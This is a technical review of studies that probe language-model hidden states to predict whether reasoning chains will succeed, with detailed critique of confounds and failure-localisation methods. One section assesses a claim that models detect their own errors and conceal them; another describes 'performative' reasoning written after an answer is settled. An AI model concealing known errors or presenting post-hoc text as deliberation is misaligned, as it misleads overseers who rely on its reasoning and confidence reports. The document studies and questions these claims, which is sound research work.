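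They interpret the saving as a sign that models contain information about correctness but don't use it. Another possible explanation is that models continue reasoning because training that rewards only right answers doesn't penalise an extra check, which may sometimes catch a mistake.

Later studies support the general finding more than the exact saving. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models to predict how often their final answers would be right, with Brier scores from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.121 for the 14-billion one. The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. For comparison, always guessing 0.85 for a model that is right 85% of the time would score about 0.13. *Tracing the Traces* measures how far and in what way hidden states move during a chain, and finds that this predicts accuracy better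 than confidence measures taken from the output. One of its signals compares earlier states with the final one, so it is more useful for choosing among finished chains than for deciding when to stop an unfinished one.

### A settled answer can be wrong

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report much earlier signals and larger savings in *Reasoning Theater*, but like Cox and colleagues, they predict which answer the model will give, not whether it is right. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Redux (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

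Three methods tracked the answer through each chain. An attention probe read the hidden states so far, a prompt forced the model to answer immediately, and a second language model read the text and reported which answer, if any, the chain had reached. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the second model could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Smaller models also settled on an answer later on MMLU-Redux, so models seem to settle early on questions they find easy.

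The paper calls the text after such an early commitment "performative", because it reads like deliberation after the answer is already settled. The size of the gap depends partly on the comparison, since the probe always gives a best guess, while the reader was allowed to decline to name an answer. This option was meant to keep the reader from solving the question itself. Otherwise, on easy questions, another strong model could often predict DeepSeek-R1's choice just by knowing the right answer.

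Reading a single token didn't work for this target. According to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, the best attention probe averaged 88% accuracy over all positions on MMLU-Redux. Linear probes on single tokens reached at most 32%, against 25% for guessing. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* likewise found last-token and average pooling close to random, while maximum pooling reached AUROCs of up to 0.95 on some of its safety and mathematics tasks. Zhang and colleagues read single tokens just after an answer, not at arbitrary points.

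A probe that predicts the model's final answer can save tokens even if it can't tell whether that answer is correct. If a model will get 90 of 100 questions right and a probe can read all 100 final answers at the first token, stopping there saves almost the whole chain and keeps accuracy at 90%. Goodfire reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. These savings aren't directly comparable with the 24% on MATH, where the model has to work out an answer instead of choosing from four options.

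A probe can also assign high confidence to an answer that the model later changes. In one DeepSeek-R1 chain about Python, the probe gave 90% to an option that follows the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the chain identified the question as being about Python 3, and the model changed its answer. With a threshold of 90%, Boppana and colleagues' stopping rule would have ended the chain before this correction.

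## Ruling out difficulty, length and answers already in the text

A probe can reach a high AUROC without detecting anything about how an attempt is going. It may recognise a hard question, a long chain or an answer that is already in the text. Seven checks catch the most common errors:

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Split the data by question | The probe recognises questions from its training set |
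| Cut the text before any stated answer | The probe checks an answer instead of forecasting one |
| Give outputs enough tokens to finish | "Wrong" partly means "cut off" |
| Add length, token confidence and question difficulty to the baseline | The probe repeats what simpler measurements predict |
| Train a text-only classifier on the same prefix | The prediction needs only the visible words |
| Compare attempts at the same question | The probe ranks questions, not attempts |
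| Resample questions for intervals | Many answers to a few questions look like strong evidence |

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin applies all seven, but added some only after earlier versions of the work had gone wrong. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin's linear probe reads the hidden states of three layers on each pass, averaged over the prompt and the start of the answer. The main task is a set of artificial logic questions, in which the model gets a few facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It answers each question four times.

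### Splits, cuts and token limits

An earlier paper by Kirin built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random, so rows from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets. This inflated the results. The size of this error varies, and a researcher can't know it in advance. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probes Gemma 2 9B for its response to altered reasoning steps, and ignoring the question groups changed its results by 2 percentage points or less. Splitting by question avoids the error and takes no extra work.

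Kirin's first test on the logic task cut each answer at the words "FINAL ANSWER". Adding hidden states to simple text measurements seemed to raise AUROC by 0.111. But models often state their conclusion and then repeat it on the final line. Of the 1,557 answers that a program could parse, 871 (56%) stated the correct conclusion before the cut. The probe may therefore have been predicting success or only evaluating an answer already in the text.

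The cut for GSM8K fell at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. This kept the correct number out of the text, but it had a different fault, because it made the length of the text depend on whether the model had found that number, which is almost the same as the correctness label.

Kirin then cut every logic answer at 48 tokens. This was the longest prefix at which at least 75% of training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, a rule Kirin fixed before generating the data. A program removed the answers that had already stated a conclusion by then, and Kirin read 20 of the remaining prefixes to check it. The program still missed 15 answers that used a bold "Final Answer" heading, but leaving them out hardly changed the result.

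The token limit caused the largest labelling error. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of the GSM8K answers counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of the answers that the program could parse when the limit was 448. A check on 600 problems found that the original procedure had marked 747 correct answers as wrong, out of 2,400 answers in total.

Fixing the limit left only 21 wrong answers in the GSM8K test set, below the minimum of 30 that Kirin had set, so Kirin ran another test on 2,000 problems. On the logic task, Kirin left out the roughly one quarter of answers that never reached a readable conclusion. The results apply only to answers that finish, and a live monitor can't identify those answers at token 48.

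### Difficulty in the baseline

Because the cut is at a fixed length, Kirin's first baseline used only token confidence, measured as the mean and the lowest log-probability of the 48 tokens. On 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.515, compared with 0.758 for the hidden states.

The model makes more mistakes on questions that need more proof steps, but this baseline used no information about the question. Kirin generated a second set of 1,164 questions with deeper proofs and added six properties of each question to the baseline: prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

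| Questions and baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain from hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, token confidence and six facts | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Same, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

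With the six facts in the baseline, the gain falls to about 0.05 and its interval includes zero. Kirin calls the result unresolved. Whether the interval includes zero depends on how the software breaks ties when it divides the questions into folds for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random tie orders.

Kirin included the correct option in the baseline, although no live system would know it, because the hidden states already encode it after 48 tokens. On 155 first-set answers that turned out wrong, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model chose 17% of the time. A probe could therefore forecast failure from the correct option alone if, for example, the model does worse when that option is "unknown".

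The figures for "hidden states alone" and "both" are identical in the first two rows because Kirin mistakenly compressed 24,576 hidden-state entries together with a handful of surface features, which nearly erased the surface features. The combined probe therefore hardly used the baseline and can't show what hidden states add to it. For the last two rows, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards. Part of the drop from 0.153 to 0.053 may come from this change, so the two figures don't show how much of the signal comes from difficulty.

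### A high AUROC from the question alone

With only one attempt per question, even a perfect-looking AUROC can't show that a probe detects how the attempt is going. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains this by dividing the AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts answer the same question. With one attempt per question, λ is zero, so only the ranking between questions counts.

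Sampling several attempts per question barely changes this if the researcher still scores them all together. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of 100 questions. It always solves 40 questions, never solves another 40, and gets two attempts right on each of the remaining 20. That makes 200 right and 200 wrong attempts, which form 40,000 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. Only 80 of those pairs come from the same question. A score based only on each question's success rate has an AUROC of 0.98. Perfectly ranking the attempts within each question as well would raise it by just 0.001.

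Real data show much the same pattern. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, though there was usually only one other attempt. This score uses neither the question's text nor the solution itself, yet it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873.

Bulut also rebuilt the probe from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, which had reached 0.84 after four tokens, using a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. The rebuilt probe scored 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions. Within those problems, it stayed close to chance at all ten positions tested up to token 512.

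That probe had learned from differences between problems, so it may have missed a weaker signal within them. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe. It was still at chance after four tokens, but reached 0.556 after 32. The signal came mainly from three problems where failures were rare. In two of those, the failing solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model answered without working through the problem. Bulut tested only mathematics here, and re-scored the solutions with a compressed copy of the model. The finding covers only the first 512 tokens, so there could be a stronger signal later, for instance just after an intermediate answer.

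Recognising hard questions can still help a system decide which ones to pass to a larger model, but it doesn't help the system choose between two attempts at the same question.

### The question's text against the hidden state

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) shows how much the usefulness of hidden states can vary between models. The probes read the last token of short factual questions, so they test forecasts made before any answer rather than during a reasoning chain. Kazei compares the probes with the best of four baselines, which use the question's words, simple numerical features, the subject area and a human label for expected difficulty.

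On Kazei's 784 questions, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B added little. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline on all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the model's training data ended. On the obscure questions among these, it was 2.5 points less accurate. The results varied by 3 to 6 points between folds, so none of these differences is clear.

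On two other sets of factual questions, hidden states added much more for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-1.7B. The gains were about 25 points versus 4 on PopQA, and 21 versus 10 on TriviaQA. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B gained only about 6 points on PopQA. Testing only one of these models could therefore mislead a researcher about how much hidden states add in general.

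A split by question may not be enough, because near-duplicate questions can fall on both sides of it. An automated check of 400 questions in Kazei's data flagged 63 groups of near-duplicates. This overlap could help the text baselines as much as the probe.

### Position in the chain

Length can become a confound again when a probe reads many points in each chain. Suppose 100 right chains have 10 sentences each, 100 wrong chains have 30, and each sentence is labeled with its chain's outcome. All sentences after the tenth come from wrong chains, so a score that simply falls with position has an AUROC of 0.83.

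Hidden states contain information about a token's position in the chain. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a chain a token came from. Across three small reasoning models, the probes' accuracy was between about 27% and 36%, compared with 10% for guessing. On chains of more than 16,000 tokens, longer than any in training, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the probes may be detecting the token count and the expected length of the chain rather than how far the reasoning has progressed.

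A researcher can compare prefixes at the same token position or add position to the baseline. Neither method fully controls for expected length, because two hidden states at token 500 may still differ in how much text is likely to follow.

### Readers of the same text

A text-only classifier tests whether the visible words are enough for the prediction. The kind that takes the least compute uses TF-IDF, which counts words and short strings and gives less weight to common ones. On Kirin's first set, TF-IDF reached 0.641 from the prompt and the same 48 tokens, well below the probe's 0.758. Kirin then fine-tuned two language models to read the same text: DeBERTa-v3-large, a model often used for classification, and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

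| Method | First set | First set, labelled by the first answer given | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.683 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 | 0.523 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.617 | 0.651 |

DeBERTa matched the probe on both sets under the original labels. A researcher who had tried only TF-IDF or Qwen could have concluded that the signal was missing from the text. However, Ouro-RLTT often keeps writing after it has answered, and may give a second answer. Labelling by the first answer changed 77 of 1,745 labels and lowered DeBERTa's score to 0.523. This result may be unstable, because the test set then had only 29 wrong answers and Kirin trained each reader from a single random start.

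Simple features can also predict correctness fairly well when the classifier has the whole chain. *ReasonOps* (2026) sorts the parts of a chain into types such as inferring and hypothesising. On easy problems, the balance between committed and reflective types predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, but on hard problems, right and wrong chains didn't differ significantly on this measure. A probe tested mostly on easy problems could score higher by detecting such differences in style.

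### Two attempts at one question

The cleanest control for difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. Kirin's second set had 73 such pairs among its test questions. Kirin also scored all 237 pairs in the data, each with a probe trained on other questions. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method scored the right attempt higher.

| Method | 73 test pairs | All 237 pairs |
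|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 52% | 57% |
| Hidden-state probe | 74% | 71% |
| TF-IDF | 75% | 76% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 72% | 74% |

The question's difficulty can't explain the probe's 74%. A word counter does just as well, so the result doesn't depend on access to the hidden states. On the first set, however, the probe beat the text readers over all pairs, though not clearly on the 57 test pairs.

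The signal also correlates with how soon the model will answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the right attempt gave its answer later than the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the other 52 pairs. It may be detecting that the model is about to answer too quickly, which fits the short failures that Bulut found. Almost all of these answers came after token 48, so the probe is still forecasting, but it may be forecasting length.

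The result hasn't carried over to other settings. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and the answer came at nearly the same point in right and wrong attempts. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a version of the model without the final stage of training, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. The intervals for both figures include 50%. The second test had a particular weakness, because in most of the prefixes that Kirin read, the model was still inventing extra answer options after 32 tokens and had not begun to reason.

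### Intervals that count questions

A confidence interval should reflect the number of questions, not the number of attempts. Kirin draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each one, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When comparing two methods, Kirin uses the same draws for both, so an unusually easy draw affects both.

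For the 73 pairs, which come from 43 questions, this gives an interval of 64% to 83%. Treating the pairs as independent would give almost the same interval, because most questions have only one or two pairs. The difference grows with more attempts per question. On 1,024 attempts at 128 problems, the interval for Bulut's rebuilt probe is 0.735 to 0.919, roughly twice as wide as it would be if the attempts were independent.

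### A claim that models conceal their errors

Yuan, Su and colleagues argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their own errors and conceal them, a much stronger conclusion than Kirin's. Their main evidence is that a probe on the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.787, while a text classifier reaches 0.590. They call the difference of 0.197 a concealment gap.

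Yuan and colleagues' text classifier used TF-IDF on the words of the first step alone. The hidden state also drew on the question, so some of the gap between the classifier and the probe may reflect the question's difficulty. Kirin's TF-IDF classifier was given the question and still scored 0.118 below the probe, but a DeBERTa classifier closed that gap. Yuan and colleagues did not test a stronger text classifier. They also report the sample behind the 0.787 as 89 chains in one table and 200 in another, so it is unclear whether the probe and the text classifier were scored on the same chains.

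Yuan and colleagues give an example of an error that a word counter misses. When calculating how much milk a farm produces in a week, the model multiplies the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. The probe gives this chain an error score of 0.932. Yuan and colleagues write that no surface cue separates it from a correct chain, but anyone who checks the calculation can find the mistake in the text.

The models' stated confidence is also weak evidence of concealment. When asked to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.87 for right chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. The ratings still carried some information about errors, predicting them with an AUROC of 0.674. Subhnil and colleagues also note that instruction-tuned models commonly give high scores to wrong answers, and a model can rate nearly everything 4 or 5 without concealing anything.

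The headline AUROC of 0.953 was measured at the last token of the finished chain, after the model had stated its answer, so it shows how well the probe checks an answer rather than how early it can predict correctness. The paper doesn't explain why the same kind of probe scored only 0.800 on the 89 chains.

Cut-off chains are one possible cause. The settings limit chains of thought to 512 tokens. A chain that hits the limit stops partway through its working and would normally count as wrong, and a last-token probe could easily detect the cut-off. The probe would lose this advantage on the 89 chains if most of them were complete. Some of the accuracy figures would fit this explanation, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 33% of the problems and the 14-billion one solved 65%. But a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, which would normally need long chains, solved 76%. Testing this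 explanation would require a count of the unfinished chains.

Yuan and colleagues did compare attempts at the same problem, using probes on complete chains. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. The table gives d, the difference in standard deviations between the average error scores of wrong and right solutions. The approximate AUROC is again Φ(d/√2).

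| Model | Problems with both outcomes | d | Approximate AUROC within problems | AUROC across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.762 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.852 |

For three models, the probe seems to detect something about the particular attempt, though much less than the figures across problems suggest. For the 14-billion-parameter model the effect is close to zero, and for the DeepSeek model it is reversed. The reversal is probably noise, given only 14 problems and a p-value of 0.447, but the data don't support a positive effect either. The paper's text reports effects between 0.55 and 0.83, which doesn't match its table. None of these comparisons tests the first step, so the early forecast of 0.787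 has no control for difficulty.

### Information in the text and in the model

Kirin's text readers also don't show that the model lacks information about how its answer will turn out. The model computes its hidden states from the question and the text so far, so anything a probe can read in them could in principle be worked out from that text, if only by running the same model on it. The text therefore always holds at least as much information about the outcome as the hidden states do, whatever the model represents. A good enough text reader can match any probe, and a reader that fails to do so is too weak to extract the information the text contains.

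The text may also contain information about correctness because the hidden states contained it first. Suppose a model's hidden state makes a hasty answer likely, so the model skips its usual list of facts. A classifier trained on the text can learn that a missing list predicts failure, but the hidden state that led to the omission contained that information before the text did.

A text reader that matches the probe still changes which explanation is more likely. When a word counter does as well as the probe, the probe may simply be responding to the same words, and the result gives no reason to suppose that the model keeps an estimate of its own success. A match that only a large fine-tuned reader can achieve is weaker evidence that the probe is only responding to words, because that reader may have to work out much the same thing as the model. Kirin treats the hidden states as a convenient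 source of this information, but not a unique one. They are convenient mostly because the model has already computed them, so a linear probe adds almost no computation, while DeBERTa has to process the whole text again.

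## Finding the step where a chain goes wrong

A system that predicts a chain will probably fail can stop it or start again from the question. To keep the sound part and redo only the rest, the system must also locate the step where the chain went wrong. A probe trained on copied outcomes is not directly trained to do this. Subhnil and colleagues tested such probes, as well as probes trained on the failing steps themselves, and no single probe located the failure better than a rule that uses only the chain's length. Other researchers report more success, but with different targets, such as a wrong sum or the first invalid step.

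### Why a falling score need not mark the error

The obvious method, looking for the largest drop in the probe's score along the chain, can fail even when the probe estimates the continuation value perfectly. If a failed chain starts with a 0.7 chance of success, the estimate has to fall by 0.7 in total, but it might fall by 0.035 at each of 20 steps, in which case no single step caused the failure.

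Some real chains seem to decline like this. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, sampled rollouts at the paragraph breaks of a chain by Qwen3-14B. The success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.19 with a few rises on the way, but no change between neighbouring points was large enough to rule out noise. The average change was about −0.05, and reliably detecting a change of that size takes roughly 1,600 rollouts at each of the two points. Across three reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, 16 rollouts per point could distinguish only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes from noise.

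A probe's score can also fall for reasons unrelated to any error. Wrong chains tend to be longer, so a probe may lower its score because the chain is still going. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe scored the failing step 0.035 lower on average than the other steps of the same chain, but only 0.005 lower than steps at a similar relative position. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference shrank from 0.021 to 0.002, with an interval that includes zero. Almost all of the apparent drop therefore came from the step's position in the chain.

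The shape of the curve also depends on the model. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the scores of right and wrong chains from Qwen2.5-3B were furthest apart at the first step, with a gap of 0.41. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 along the chain. The early gap may reflect the question's difficulty rather than a mistake.

### The first error and the last chance

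The place where a chain "goes wrong" can mean its first invalid step or the step after which the model hardly ever recovers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives a simple way to see the difference. Each step has a probability α of breaking valid reasoning and a probability β of repairing broken reasoning. If the reasoning is valid with probability p before a step, then afterwards it is valid with probability

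p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

In the earlier algebra example, the first invalid step was step 2, but the model repaired that error and could still have reached the correct answer until step 4. A step can end the model's chance of reaching the correct answer without containing an error, because the model may choose a valid method that it can't carry out.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for invalid steps in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's solutions to competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged each paragraph, and people checked its judgements. More than 85% of the transitions from a valid paragraph to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the chain. The failing steps that Subhnil and colleagues found came much later, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the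 8-billion-parameter one. The two targets can clearly be far apart, but the size of this gap is hard to interpret, because the models, problems and step lengths differ and noisy rollouts tend to make a chain seem lost later than it was.

Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from just before the first error. In a little over 20% of the failed chains, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, none did, so going back to that point would probably not have helped.

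### What the correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues sampled about four chains from each of the two models for each of 35,854 hard problems. Their correctness probe is a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters. It reads hidden states from two layers at one token per step, and its training label is the copied outcome. On new problems, its score at the final step had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

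A classifier with no access to hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one. It used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks or backtracks, where the answer appears, and how many sentences there are. The probe beat this classifier by about 0.035, which is clearly above zero but below the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe picks up some information that the features miss.

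They then counted how many wrong chains the probe scored at 0.5 or higher, which they call misses.

| Type of wrong chain | Missed, 4 billion parameters | Missed, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates depend a good deal on the cutoff. About 83% of the larger model's chains are right, so a calibrated probe with little information about a chain will score it at around 0.8. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong chains but raise more false alarms. For the 8-billion model, the probe missed chains lost partway 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses, after controls for length, answer position, difficulty and the best success rate available at the start. For the 4-billion model, the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth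 counting.

A good estimate of the continuation value would give the reverse order, because a near miss still has some chance of success at its last prefix and a lost chain has almost none. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored a random lost chain above a random near miss 76% of the time. This may be because a lost chain has often settled on a wrong answer, and so resembles the many chains that have settled on a right one, while a near miss has not yet settled on an answer. The experiments don't test this explanation.

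A second probe on the same hidden states usually ranked near misses above lost chains, reversing the first probe's order. Its label for right chains was still the outcome, but its label for wrong chains was the success rate of the rollouts at each prefix. On the 4-billion model, it ranked the lost chain higher only 36% of the time, compared with 67% for the first probe. On the 8-billion model, it did so 40% of the time. The difference in labels may explain the reversal. At the end of a wrong chain, the first probe's label is 0 whatever the type of failure. The second probe's label might be 0.4 for a near miss and 0 for a lost chain, so training directly pushes the near miss's score higher. The labels may not explain the whole reversal, because the two probes also differ in which steps they can attend to, how they weight steps and how long they train. Anyone who ranks failures by a probe's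 score should therefore check what its training rewarded.

Miss rates were nearly the same for capability gaps and chains lost partway. A separate classifier distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without access to the model's internal activations. Its inputs came from transcoders, which approximate a model's MLP modules with a large number of mostly inactive features. With ordinary hidden states as inputs, the same classifier reached 0.65.

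### Pointing at the failing step

To find the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues trained what they call a pointer probe. It reads a finished chain from the 4-billion-parameter model forwards and backwards, and estimates for each step the probability that the chain went wrong there. Its training data included 8,971 chains with a labelled failing step. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the label.

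Because failing steps tend to come late, the natural baseline is to guess late. For a chain with L steps, the length rule picks step

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75 and 21 steps, it picks step 15 and scores a hit if the label is anywhere from 13 to 17. The table also includes a value probe, trained to predict rollout success rates, which takes the failing step to be the point where its own predictions fall to 0.1 and stay there.

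| Probe and model | Test chains | Probe hits | Length rule hits | Runs above the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer, 4 billion | 2,289 | 46.3% or 45.2%, by weighting | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer, 4 billion, separate set of labels | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Value, 4 billion | 205 to 242 per run | 36.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Value, 8 billion | 2,805 to 2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

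The score of 0 out of 10 is less bad than it looks, because all ten runs used the same training and test problems and the average difference with the better weighting was only 0.6 percentage points (interval −2.6 to +1.4). The pointer probe is about as good as the length rule, which is still disappointing for a probe that uses the whole chain.

Some results suggest that the pointer probe learned something besides length. In each run, on about a third of the chains, either the probe or the length rule was right but not both, and each was right on roughly half of these. The probes were also trained on a side task, classifying the type of failure, with either equal weights on all types or extra weight on rare ones. Subhnil and colleagues averaged the five probes trained with each weighting, which should cancel some of the random variation between runs. The averaged probe beat the length rule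 by 2.6 points with extra weight on rare types (interval 0.2 to 5.0) and by 1.7 points with equal weights (interval including zero).

A search with rollouts seems to do far better than the probe. It checks the success rate at selected steps to narrow down where the chain went wrong. On 818 chains it came within two steps of the label 80.4% of the time, after checking an average of 6.6 prefixes per chain. But this was a replay using stored success rates, which also define the labels. The 80.4% therefore measures how often the search can still locate the step when it skips some prefixes, while the probe had to predict the step from hidden states. A search with fresh rollouts would probably score lower, because noise in those rollouts would add to the noise in the labels. It would also need 26 to 53 rollouts per chain, at four to eight per prefix.

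One of the two main weaknesses of the negative result for probes is a mistake in how the researchers stored the hidden states. They processed chains in batches and padded the shorter ones at the front, but didn't shift the reading positions to match, so readings could be up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the chains, the reading meant for the final step fell in an earlier step. They didn't rescore any results with corrected positions. Every step has at least 400 tokens, so a reading should be off by at most about one step, and a hit allows an error of two steps. The more serious problem may be that the probe often read an arbitrary token instead of the end of a step.

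The other weakness is the labels, which rest on 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score against them. Subhnil and colleagues think the labels are a bigger problem than the misplaced readings, and the success of one averaged probe partly supports this view. Their results also cover only mathematics and one model family, and they didn't test the pointer probe on the 8-billion-parameter model.

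### Wrong sums and annotated errors

Two studies got better results on different tasks. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) detect wrong additions in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, and Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for the first step marked as wrong in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* The second task is close to that of Ni and colleagues' step-level probe, which judged whether each step was valid.

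| | Subhnil and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Alvarez and Baheri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | step after which the model rarely recovers | sum with a wrong hundreds digit | first step marked as wrong |
| Source of labels | rollouts | exact arithmetic | labels supplied with the datasets |
| Text | long chains on hard mathematics | additions, alone or in short word problems | solutions and factual texts from four datasets |
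| Task | choose one step of a finished chain | judge one given sum | flag the first step above a threshold |
| Simple baseline | length rule | guessing the more common class | token entropy and others, but no position rule |

Sun and colleagues read Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the result of a three-digit addition. Some of their detectors use two probes, one for the digit the model is about to write and one for the correct digit, and report an error when their outputs differ. Others predict the error directly. Most were more than 90% accurate on isolated sums. They were 80% to 90% accurate on sums in chains with a fixed format, and the best reached 72% in free-form chains. Guessing would be about 50% accurate.

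A detector trained on the chain data could learn to use position instead of correctness, because the right examples are always the first sum in a chain, while the wrong ones can come later. Detectors trained only on isolated sums can't have learned this shortcut, and they still reached about 85% on the chains with a fixed format, so the signal seems to concern the arithmetic.

Judging individual sums this well is still far from enough to find an error in a chain. Suppose the first mistake is in the tenth sum, and the detector judges each sum correctly with an independent probability of 0.85. The chance that it passes nine sums and flags the tenth is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Errors are also much rarer in practice than in the balanced test data. Gemma got only 1% of about 320,000 isolated sums wrong. At that rate, even a detector that is 95% accurate on right and wrong sums alike would raise about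 five false alarms for every real error it found. A calculator can also check a sum perfectly once the model has written it, so the detector's main advantage is a slightly earlier warning.

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair flagged steps by telling the model that the step looked suspicious and asking it to redo the calculation. The best messages corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). The 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake stayed correct.

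Some errors in longer problems may be detectable even earlier. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used synthetic word problems in which a program can identify the first wrong quantity exactly. Many mistakes occurred when the model's hidden states incorrectly marked a quantity as necessary or ready to compute, and some of these could be detected before the model wrote its first step.

Alvarez and Baheri average the hidden states in each step and track how the average changes from one step to the next. They built two detectors. The "teacher" compares each step with the average of the correct steps in the same solution. This requires step labels even at test time, so the teacher can show that a pattern exists but can't be used on an unlabelled chain. The "student" learns from the teacher and the labels, and needs only hidden states at test time. The table shows how often each method found the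 first error in two of the four datasets, ProcessBench and the similar PRM800K.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 34.4% | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Token entropy | 46.3% | 43.8% |

On ProcessBench, the student did worse than token entropy at finding the first error, contrary to the paper's general claim that both detectors beat the baselines. Its AUROC for separating right steps from wrong ones was higher, though, at 0.75 against 0.57. A score can have a high AUROC and still be poor at finding the first error because Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong, which favors any score that rises along the solution. Take two ten-step solutions with first errors at steps 4 and 8. Using the step number itself as the score gives an AUROC of 0.92, but any threshold picks the same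 step in both solutions and so finds at most one of the errors. The paper doesn't report results for a length rule, which would have shown how much of the student's success on PRM800K comes from position.

The student also transferred badly. When Alvarez and Baheri trained it on the other three datasets and tested it on PRM800K, it found 9.7% of the first errors. When they tested it on a different language model from the one it was trained on, its AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59. That drop is less worrying, because the entries of a hidden state mean different things in different models, and a user would normally train a new detector for each model.

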